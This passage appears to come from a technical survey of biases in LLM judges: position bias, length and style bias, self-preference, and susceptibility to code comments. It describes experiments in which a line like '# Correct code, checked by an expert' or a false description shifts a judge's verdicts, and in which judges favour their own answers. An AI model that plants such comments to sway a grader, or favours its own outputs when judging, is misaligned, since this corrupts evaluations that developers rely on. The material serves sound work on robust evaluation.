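A verdict can change when the answers are swapped because the judge favors a position or because it picks between the answers partly at random. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates the two effects. Suppose there are no ties and the judge's picks in the two orders are independent. If the judge picks a given answer with probability p in either order, its verdict will change with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, regardless of content, its verdict will change with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. A rate of changed verdicts well above 50% therefore points to position bias, while a lower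 rate could have either cause.

Random changes in a judge's verdicts could produce a conflict rate of up to 67% when ties are allowed, so they can't explain ChatGPT's 82.5%. They could explain GPT-4's 46.3%, but they wouldn't consistently favour one position, and Vicuna's wins fell from 41 to 19 when its answers moved from first to second place.

Repeating the same prompt without a swap gives a more direct check. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) ran this check on models that judge edited images. One of them, qwen3.5, reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same and 60.9% when the images swapped places.

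### Two answers from the same model

Zheng and colleagues made the test as hard as they could. ChatGPT answered each of MT-Bench's 80 first-turn questions twice, with some randomness, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
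| ChatGPT | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining replies were in the wrong format. People might not have been able to tell some of these answers apart either. When the two answers were identical, the judges' verdict was always a tie.

Claude-v1's bias was partly a preference for the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it now favoured the second answer more often than the first.

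ChatGPT favoured the first answer in this test but the second in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used a different prompt and different answers. A newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also changed direction between tasks in Brocai and Becker's *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026). When it compared school texts by how easy they were to understand, 97% of its inconsistent verdicts favoured the first text. When it compared student essays, only 3% favoured the first essay. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that figure to correct its verdicts on another.

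GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 86% of comparisons in coding and in maths, but for only 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. All the inconsistent coding verdicts favoured the first answer. These figures seem to combine results from the five prompts that Zheng and colleagues tried, because the average over all eight subjects, 64.5%, is also GPT-4's average over those prompts. If so, the 86% for coding comes from 50 comparisons on only ten questions.

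### Consistent and wrong

A judge can prefer the same program in both orders and still be wrong. If it favors tidy comments and doesn't trace the loop, it may reject the correct `s[::-1]` both times in favor of the string-reversing function that drops the first character. Its conflict rate and accuracy on this pair would then both be 0%.

GPT-4 was as consistent on maths as on coding, yet Zheng and colleagues found it approving wrong answers to maths problems it could solve. They write that judges are more confident on maths and coding questions even though their judgments can often be wrong.

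Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgments to the prompt, GPT-4's consistency on similar answers rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human raters stayed about the same. ChatGPT also became more consistent, but it went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. The longer prompt cost four times as much.

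### When one answer is clearly better

Position bias matters less when the answers differ a lot in quality. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 67.5% of comparisons between ChatGPT and Claude-v1, 73.8% of those between ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% of those between ChatGPT and the untuned LLaMA-13B. Wang and colleagues also found that order had a large effect when GPT-4's scores for the two answers were within a point of each other, and little effect when they were three or more points apart.

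In a simple model, position bias affects the verdict much more when the two answers are close in quality. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that A beats B as 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in their strength. A fixed bonus b for whichever answer comes first can represent position bias, so that Δ becomes Δ + b when A is first and Δ − b when it is second. With b = 1, two equally good answers each win 73% of the time in first place and 27% in second. If A is much better, with Δ = 4, it wins 99% of the time in first place and 95% in second.

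StarChat's comparison with its base model resembles that of ChatGPT with LLaMA-13B, since both compare a tuned assistant with a model that only continues text. The order of answers probably affected very few of the 115 verdicts if GPT-4 was the judge, but this is much less certain if ChatGPT was. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to Alpaca on 92.5% of questions in either order, while ChatGPT preferred it on 37.5% or 90% depending on the order. Alpaca was a stronger opponent than an untuned model, but the result shows that order can override a difference that a better judge detects in either order.

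Hugging Face could have checked whether answer order explained the 95.6% figure by running the 115 comparisons again with the answers swapped. If the figure had stayed the same, order would have been ruled out as the explanation. At the prices Wang and colleagues paid, the rerun would have cost about $3 with GPT-4 or 14 cents with ChatGPT.

### Three remedies

The strictest remedy is to count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and to count everything else as a tie. Zheng and colleagues used this rule for their main results. Applied to Wang and colleagues' verdicts, it would leave Vicuna with at most 19 wins against ChatGPT when GPT-4 is the judge, and at most two when ChatGPT is. In the second case, at least 66 of the 80 comparisons would be ties, so the rule would avoid a misleading result but leave few decisive verdicts to learn from. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* describes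 a more lenient version, which keeps the winner if the other order produced a tie and leaves a pair unresolved only if the two orders produced opposite winners.

Developers can also **average over both orders**. Vicuna's average win rate against ChatGPT is 37.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and 42.5% with ChatGPT. These averages are five points apart, whereas the judges' results in a single order ranged from 2.5% to 82.5%. The average favours neither position, but it pulls win rates towards 50% and so understates the better assistant's lead. Suppose A's answer is better on 80% of questions, and a judge picks the better answer in both orders on 40% of questions but picks by position alone on the other 60%. A's average win rate will be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

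Averaging preserves more information when the judge gives scores. Suppose a judge would give A's answer 7 and B's answer 6.5, but adds a point to whichever comes first. With A first, the scores are 8 and 6.5, and A wins. With B first, B wins by 7.5 to 7. The strict rule would call this a tie, while the averages, 7.5 for A and 7 for B, recover A's half-point lead. The same two results also show how large the bias is. *AgentLens* (2026), a system for evaluating coding agents, splits its side-by-side scores in this way. If d₁ is the first answer's lead when A comes first and d₂ is the first answer's lead when B comes first, then

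difference between A and B = (d₁ − d₂) / 2
effect of position = (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

Here d₁ is 1.5 and d₂ is 0.5, which gives a difference of 0.5 and a position effect of 1. The calculation works only if the position effect is the same in both orders, and it may not be, since an answer that already deserves a 10 out of 10 can't get an extra point.

Putting the answers in random order is cheaper because each pair needs only one call. Over many comparisons the bias will favour both assistants about equally, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

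A developer can also **ask for the reasons before the scores**. After testing this with one reply, Wang and colleagues combined it with averaging over several replies and both orders. Accuracy is again the match with the annotators' majority verdict:

| Method | GPT-4's accuracy | ChatGPT's accuracy | Cost with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, one reply | 52.7% | 44.4% | $2.00 |
| Reasons first, one reply | 56.5% | 52.6% | $2.00 |
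| Reasons first, six replies in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% | $6.38 |
| Reasons first, three replies in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% | $6.38 |

The last two methods use the same number of replies, so the difference between them comes from the swap. The swap added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or between one and three of the 80 questions. Most of the improvement came from asking for reasons first and averaging several replies. Together, these two changes also reduced position bias, cutting ChatGPT's conflict rate from 82.5% to 35% when three replies were averaged.

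Even with all three changes, GPT-4 was wrong on 30 of the 80 questions. The average annotator agreed with the majority on 71.7% of questions, though the annotator's own vote counted towards that majority. Answer order did not cause most of GPT-4's remaining errors, since averaging had already balanced the two positions.

Wang and colleagues then had people judge the 16 questions on which GPT-4's replies varied most. This raised accuracy to 73.8% and the cost to $23.10. However, the human answers were apparently the same majority verdicts used to measure accuracy, so they were correct by definition. GPT-4 was right on about 67% of the other 64 questions.

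### Do the remedies help newer judges?

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested these methods on five newer judges. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the strict swap rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with humans from 63.5% to 68.2%. The other four gained 0.7 to 3 points, too little to rule out chance. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs in which one answer is clearly better, the same rule lowered the agreement of all five judges. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

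The difference comes from how the two benchmarks treat ties. Human raters on MT-Bench often declared ties, so a tie can be the correct verdict there. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so the strict rule discards a correct verdict whenever the judge was right in only one order. The same happens when one program passes its tests and the other fails. If the verdict changes with the order, it is better to run the code than to conclude that the programs are equally good.

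Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 58% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74% to 87% on LLMBar. The other four judges gained at most two points on MT-Bench. Better prompts can also make the swap rule more useful by reducing ties. The rule produced ties on 32.8% of Claude's comparisons with a simple prompt, but only on 12.5% when the prompt also asked for reasoning and for scores on several criteria.

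### Position bias in current judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges compare MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models weren't always better, since the older GPT-4o had a smaller gap (4.5 points) than GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time they judged the same prompt, so repeating an evaluation without swapping the answers would have made them look very reliable.

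A small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order or was otherwise unstable for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 unstable pairs.

The gap can also be small when many verdicts change. If a swap changes 20% of verdicts in favour of the first answer and another 20% in favour of the second, the gap is zero but the conflict rate is 40%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counted all changes on 1,120 pairs of answers and found conflict rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

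For code, Mittal and colleagues published judges' accuracy both overall and on stable verdicts alone. If the overall figure counts unstable verdicts as wrong, dividing it by the figure for stable verdicts gives the share that were stable. The rest changed with the order or were invalid:

| Judge | Code completions | Code edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 24% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 28% | 19% |
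| GPT-4o | 28% | 36% | 23% |
| Atla Selene 1 | 26% | 44% | 64% |

Atla Selene 1, a 70-billion-parameter model, evidently has position bias even though it was trained specifically as a judge. Mittal and colleagues also tested reward models, which can't have position bias because they score each answer separately, but they were no better overall at predicting what developers chose.

These developers' choices also show why it is risky to test a judge with the answers in only one order. In the completion set, the developer's choice always came second, so a judge that always picked the second answer would have been right every time in the original order and wrong every time after a swap.

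On pairs with a known correct answer, position bias directly lowers accuracy. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used CodeJudgeBench, where Jiang and colleagues had already found order effects. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it had to pick the working program:

| Difficulty | Accuracy with the correct program first | Accuracy with the correct program second |
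|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| Medium | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| Hard | 39.9% | 52.1% |

The gap was about as large for hard code repairs (43.0% and 54.5%). For choosing the correct test case, it was almost ten points even on easy problems. However, Zhao and colleagues report that their general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. If it missed the format on different problems in each order, that could explain part of the gap.

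Brocai and Becker argue that changed verdicts often do little harm, because they are concentrated among close pairs. When GPT-5.4-mini compared the school texts, it chose the same text in both orders for 66% of the pairs that teachers had rated closest and 96% of those furthest apart. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, was consistent on only 22% of all pairs. Yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers', almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%.

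This is reassuring for someone ranking very different assistants, but much less so for someone comparing two versions of the same assistant, whose answers will often be close in quality. Programs that look nearly the same can also differ greatly in quality. For example, changing `range(len(s) - 1, 0, -1)` to `range(len(s) - 1, -1, -1)` fixes a faulty string-reversal loop, but a judge that overlooks the change may treat the two answers as equally good and pick one by its position.

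## How length, style and family resemblance raise scores

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't correct this, because their lengths stay the same. Judges can also favour a style, such as bullet points and a confident tone, and some favour their own answers or those of closely related models. These preferences are hard to separate in practice. For example, an assistant trained on ChatGPT's answers will tend to match their length and style and repeat some of their mistakes.

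### Padding a list

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias using 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, doubling the number of items. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original. ChatGPT and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

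GPT-4 was clearly much harder to fool, but it may still have length bias in ordinary use. The test used only 23 answers, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 2% to 27%. It also covered only answers that say everything twice, an obvious defect that a judge can mark down without being able to tell how long an answer should be. Real assistants pad their answers with things that look useful, such as a second version of the function, background on Python strings or a list of general tips.

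A later experiment shows how much this kind of length can affect a GPT-4 judge. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models either to be concise without leaving out anything necessary, or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. This 41-point difference is as large as the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT, which had a win rate of 9.2%. Some of the gain may be deserved, since people often want detail, but a developer who saw only the win rates might think the model had improved. The extra detail may be less welcome in coding chats, since Mittal and colleagues found that judges value long explanations more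 than developers do.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(M + L + I),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). M is the general difference in strength between the model and the baseline. I adjusts for the instruction, since the baseline finds some instructions harder than others. L is the effect of length:

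L = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference).

The regression estimates φ, the judge's sensitivity to length, separately for each model. Because tanh flattens out for large values, an extra paragraph matters less when one answer is already much longer than the other. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term L to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results. For example, if M + I is −0.2 and L is 0.6 for some instruction, the judge prefers the model's answer with a probability of 60%. Without the length term, this drops to 45%.

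With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. The win rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places on the leaderboard. The Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This increase is encouraging but not conclusive, with a p-value of 0.07. Chatbot Arena's voters may also prefer long answers. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because human raters showed a similar bias.

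The correction assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, but a longer answer may be better because of what the extra length contains. Suppose that on some tasks an assistant writes longer functions than the baseline because it handles empty input and missing files, and the judge rightly prefers those functions. Because the assistant wins more often when its answers are longer, the regression may attribute part of its advantage to length. Setting L to zero would then remove credit the assistant had earned.

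A developer can exploit this correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters. The regression may then attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would have done well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value, which reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

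Genuine changes in length still affect the corrected figure. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a Llama 3 model trained to obey length limits could score from 23% to 29%, depending on the length it was told to aim for. The paper instead proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, so that the judge doesn't have to infer it. This suits requests for explanations, but a limit on program length could penalise code for including necessary checks.

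### Style without extra length

Two answers of the same length can differ in formatting, tone and choice of words. To study such features separately, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, proposed changing one feature of an answer while keeping its meaning and correctness, then checking whether the judge's verdict changes. Soumik used a similar approach on five newer judges. Some pairs contained an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, with no new facts. Others contained the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold text. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or the markdown version, minus the share in which it preferred the other one:

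| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers but strongly preferred markdown, so correcting for length alone would not remove its larger bias. The length scores come from 50 pairs, and the scores for GPT-4o and Claude reflect differences of only two and six pairs. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The judges could therefore recognise missing content, though three also rewarded filler.

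On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, but that would justify only some of the judges' preference. Asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. None of the methods Soumik tested reduced length bias in all the judges. He recommends converting answers to the same format before judging them, which is easy for prose but needs care with code, since Python depends on indentation.

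### Learning the manner of a stronger model

Style matters more when a model can learn it without gaining the ability that usually goes with it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

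The imitation models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also wrote a list 13% of the time, the imitation model with the most training did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and the lengths of the answers became strongly correlated with ChatGPT's. One imitation model's answer about two methods of reinforcement learning had an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT's did, but its content was completely wrong.

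The same training didn't improve the models' scores on benchmarks with known answers, and sometimes lowered them. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models didn't improve on HumanEval either, although roughly 16% of the training conversations were about code.

GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers'. But GPT-4 wasn't judging by style alone, because its ratings hardly rose with more imitation data but rose clearly with the size of the underlying model, which also improved the benchmark results. Gudibande and colleagues left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. The study shows that imitation failed to improve coding ability, but it doesn't show how far a polished style misleads someone judging code.

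Training on a stronger model's answers can teach more than style if the data closely match the task. Training on about 6,000 examples written by ChatGPT in the form of Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. A small assistant might likewise learn to write a particular kind of program from many good examples, and running its programs would show whether it had.

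### When one family of models teaches, asks and grades

Vicuna's training conversations, test questions and grades came from OpenAI's models. StarChat's evaluation was less circular because only its test prompts and grades came from those models.

If the judge resembles the model that supplied the training data, the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT often explains that `s[::-1]` reverses a string in place. An assistant trained on its answers will learn to repeat this, and a judge that makes the same mistake will mark it correct. More such training data could raise the assistant's score while making its explanations less accurate. The judge may also reward the style the assistant has copied, as GPT-4 apparently did with the imitation models.

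When a model writes the test prompts, it will probably write clear, self-contained requests of a kind it saw often in training, and few that consist of a pasted error log and the words "still broken". Every assistant gets the same prompts, but those that trained on similar requests have an advantage, and a high score may not show how well an assistant handles messier ones. Developers can avoid having one model family both write and judge the test by using requests from real users, running the code, or choosing a judge from another family.

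### Why a judge might prefer its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of closely related models. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for it by comparing judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and ChatGPT didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether the judges showed self-preference. In Hugging Face's test, GPT-4 ranked human-written answers low, which could reflect self-preference or just a preference for longer answers.

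A judge may favour its own writing because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model could identify its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text, in a roughly linear relationship. However, a distinctive style could make a model's text both easier for it to identify and more appealing to it, without recognition causing the preference.

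Familiarity is another possible cause, and it doesn't require the judge to recognise anything. Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)).

A text's perplexity is lower when the model gives its tokens higher probabilities. It would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity, since it writes by choosing tokens to which it gives a high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) found that several open models, including Vicuna and Koala, preferred low-perplexity answers more strongly than human voters did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. This would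 also explain why a judge might favour related models, whose answers have nearly as low a perplexity for it as its own.

Wataoka and colleagues couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so the perplexity explanation is a guess for those judges. They did measure GPT-4's self-preference, using votes from Chatbot Arena. When human voters preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When voters preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. That difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges in the study.

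But a judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Humans preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these comparisons and the other answer in only 278. Some of those 278 votes may have been mistakes or matters of taste, and a neutral judge might also have chosen GPT-4's answer. When one user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own list, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while the human preferred ChatGPT's, which went straight to the items.

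### Self-preference on programs with known results

Running tests can show whether a judge is right to prefer its own code. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. For code, they used MBPP+, a version of MBPP with extra tests. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately (correlation 0.90). When exactly one of the two answers was correct and a judge in the 70-billion-parameter class preferred its own, that answer was the correct one about 81% to 89% of the time on the code and general-knowledge tasks.

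When their own program was wrong, the same large models still preferred it to a correct one in roughly 50% to 75% of cases. A judge that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one, which is a simpler explanation than strong self-preference.

To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose a judge votes for its own faulty program over a correct one with a probability of 40%, and for another model's faulty program with a probability of 35%. Only the extra five points count as self-preference. These are their results for six of the 11 judges on MBPP+:

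| Judge | Probability of a vote for its own wrong program | Excess over other models' wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.8% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0% | −0.3 points |

Across all their tasks, this control removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference. On MBPP+, a statistically significant excess remained for seven of the 11 judges, though some of them had written only about 50 wrong programs that the researchers could use. The raw probabilities are lower than Chen and colleagues' figures for the same problem set. This may be partly because one study averages the probability of each vote and the other counts final verdicts.

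GPT-4 and ChatGPT showed no self-preference when Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's experiments on news summaries. Both were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's. This evidence is weaker than the results for code because a language model judged which summaries were inferior, whereas tests determined which code was inferior.

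Self-preference also varies widely among newer models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with others that had nearly the same score. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time regardless of which answer was shown first. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose the one the researchers had designated in advance 43.4% of the time. The difference gives it a self-preference score of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.23, so it tended to prefer other models' answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

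Yang and colleagues subtract the second percentage to remove general preferences for length and style, but the subtraction can't remove them fully. Either of the two outside answers could be the designated one, so a judge that prefers long answers will still choose the designated answer at most about half the time. If that judge also writes long answers, it will choose its own far more often and appear to favour itself. Only three of the 100 prompts asked for code, so the results also can't show which of these models would favour their own programs.

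### Reducing self-preference

Until recently, researchers measured self-preference much more often than they tried to reduce it, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. Yang and colleagues tested one remedy on the most biased models. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on at least three of the five won. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

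The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces a judge's bias towards its own answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and models trained to reason at length did best. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more. Both results can be true, because reasoning can help a judge reject wrong answers in general, including its own, without removing its extra leniency towards itself. The general improvement is still useful to a developer who mainly wants correct verdicts.

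Using a judge from another model family removes the most direct conflict of interest. Dubois and colleagues compared five models on AlpacaEval with three different judges, and all three ranked the models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large ranked both of them above itself. But the margins varied by judge. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% when it judged itself, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. A model with a true win rate of 40% could therefore rank above or below Mistral Large, depending on the judge.

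When code has tests, a developer can check a judge for self-preference by comparing its verdicts with the test results. Crupi and colleagues define a bias coefficient as the average of the judge's verdicts minus the average of the test results, counting an approval or a pass as 1 and anything else as 0. A coefficient of 0 doesn't mean that the verdicts are right, since false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out. Suppose 40 of the judge's own 100 functions pass and it approves 60, while 40 of another model's 100 functions pass and it approves 50. The coefficients are +0.20 and +0.10, so the judge overrates both models' code, but its own more. The developer can then have an unrelated judge grade the same 200 functions. If that judge also overrates the first model's code more than the second's, the faults in the first model's code may just be harder to spot.

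## How comments, names and prompt wording sway a judge of code

Renaming a program's variables or adding a comment normally doesn't change what the program does, but changing a single character can break it. A judge of correctness should therefore ignore names and comments and notice a changed character that breaks the program. Judge models often fail to do this. In one experiment, GPT-4o approved 85% of a set of working Python programs, but only 61% of the same programs after researchers added comments that misdescribed them.

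Here is the faulty string-reversing loop again, written out as a function:

```python
def reverse(s):
    result = ""
    for i in range(len(s) - 1, 0, -1):
        result += s[i]
    return result
```

The function returns "cb" for "abc". If another assistant submits the same function with the line `# Correct code, checked by an expert` at the top, it still returns "cb", and a judge should reject both versions for the same reason. The comment might count as evidence if a trusted reviewer had written it, but it was written by the assistant under evaluation, and any assistant can easily add such a line.

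### Six changes that leave the behaviour alone

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on such changes. They took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem they picked one working solution and one that gave wrong answers, both written by people, and removed any comments. They then altered each of the 2,000 programs in six ways.

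Three of the changes add a single comment at the top. One comment is "correct code", another describes the author as an expert, and the third describes the author as a beginner. For the fourth, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does. The fifth replaces every variable name with 24 random letters, and the sixth inserts a function that the program never calls. The researchers compiled the altered programs, and three of the researchers also checked by hand that o4-mini had changed only the comments.

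The judges saw the task and one program, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". These are the shares of Python programs that two of them approved:

| Version of the program | GPT-4o: working | GPT-4o: faulty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: working | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
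| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| False description | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Random names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

Each figure is based on 200 programs, so a difference of a point or two could be chance, but many of the differences are far larger. The pattern was similar in all five languages. GPT-4o's biggest drop in approval rate was 26.7 points, on working Java programs with false descriptions.

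The "correct code" comment had an especially strong effect on open models. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's approval rate from 49.0% to 83.3% for working Python programs and from 16.5% to 41.9% for faulty ones. With the same comment, CodeLlama 34B approved every working program and 98% of the faulty ones. The longer comments about an expert author had little effect on most judges, even though many of them included a guarantee that the result was correct. The judge has to end its reply with "correct" or "incorrect", so a comment containing one of those words may have more influence, but the experiment didn't test this.

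The comments mostly changed how readily GPT-4o approved code, and had much less effect on how well it told working code from faulty code. Half of the programs work. GPT-4o approved 61% of the unaltered programs, 71% of those with the "correct code" comment and 39% of those with false descriptions, but its accuracy stayed between 71% and 74%. Two assistants that wrote the same programs with different comments could therefore receive estimated pass rates 32 points apart. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 66% to 71% with the "correct code" comment, because the model had been too strict without the comment.

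A judge can also be stable without being accurate. CodeLlama 7B's approval rates moved by only about 4 points on average, half as much as GPT-4o's on the same Python programs, but it approved 95% of the working programs and 89% of the faulty ones to begin with. Because a judge that approved everything would be perfectly stable, any test of stability needs to be paired with a test on programs that have real bugs.

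For the same reason, the study is weak evidence about whether larger models are more easily misled. False descriptions shifted Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 19.1 points on average and the smaller 8B model's by 11.7. But the 8B model approved only 12% of the working Python programs before any change, so its approval rate had little room to fall.

These judges date from 2023 to early 2025, so the sizes of the shifts may not hold for current models.

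### Longer names, more padding and two odd verdicts

Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random letters and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. It approved fewer programs when each name was a single letter. When names had two or more letters it approved more, and the effect grew with the length of the names. The researchers suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. Unreadable names may also make bugs harder to find, and a judge that finds no bug approves the code.

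Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect across judges, but adding many did. When the researchers added eight, which made the programs more than five times as long, Gemini's approval rate rose from 80% to 89% for working programs and from 37% to 53% for faulty ones. Both increases look like length bias.

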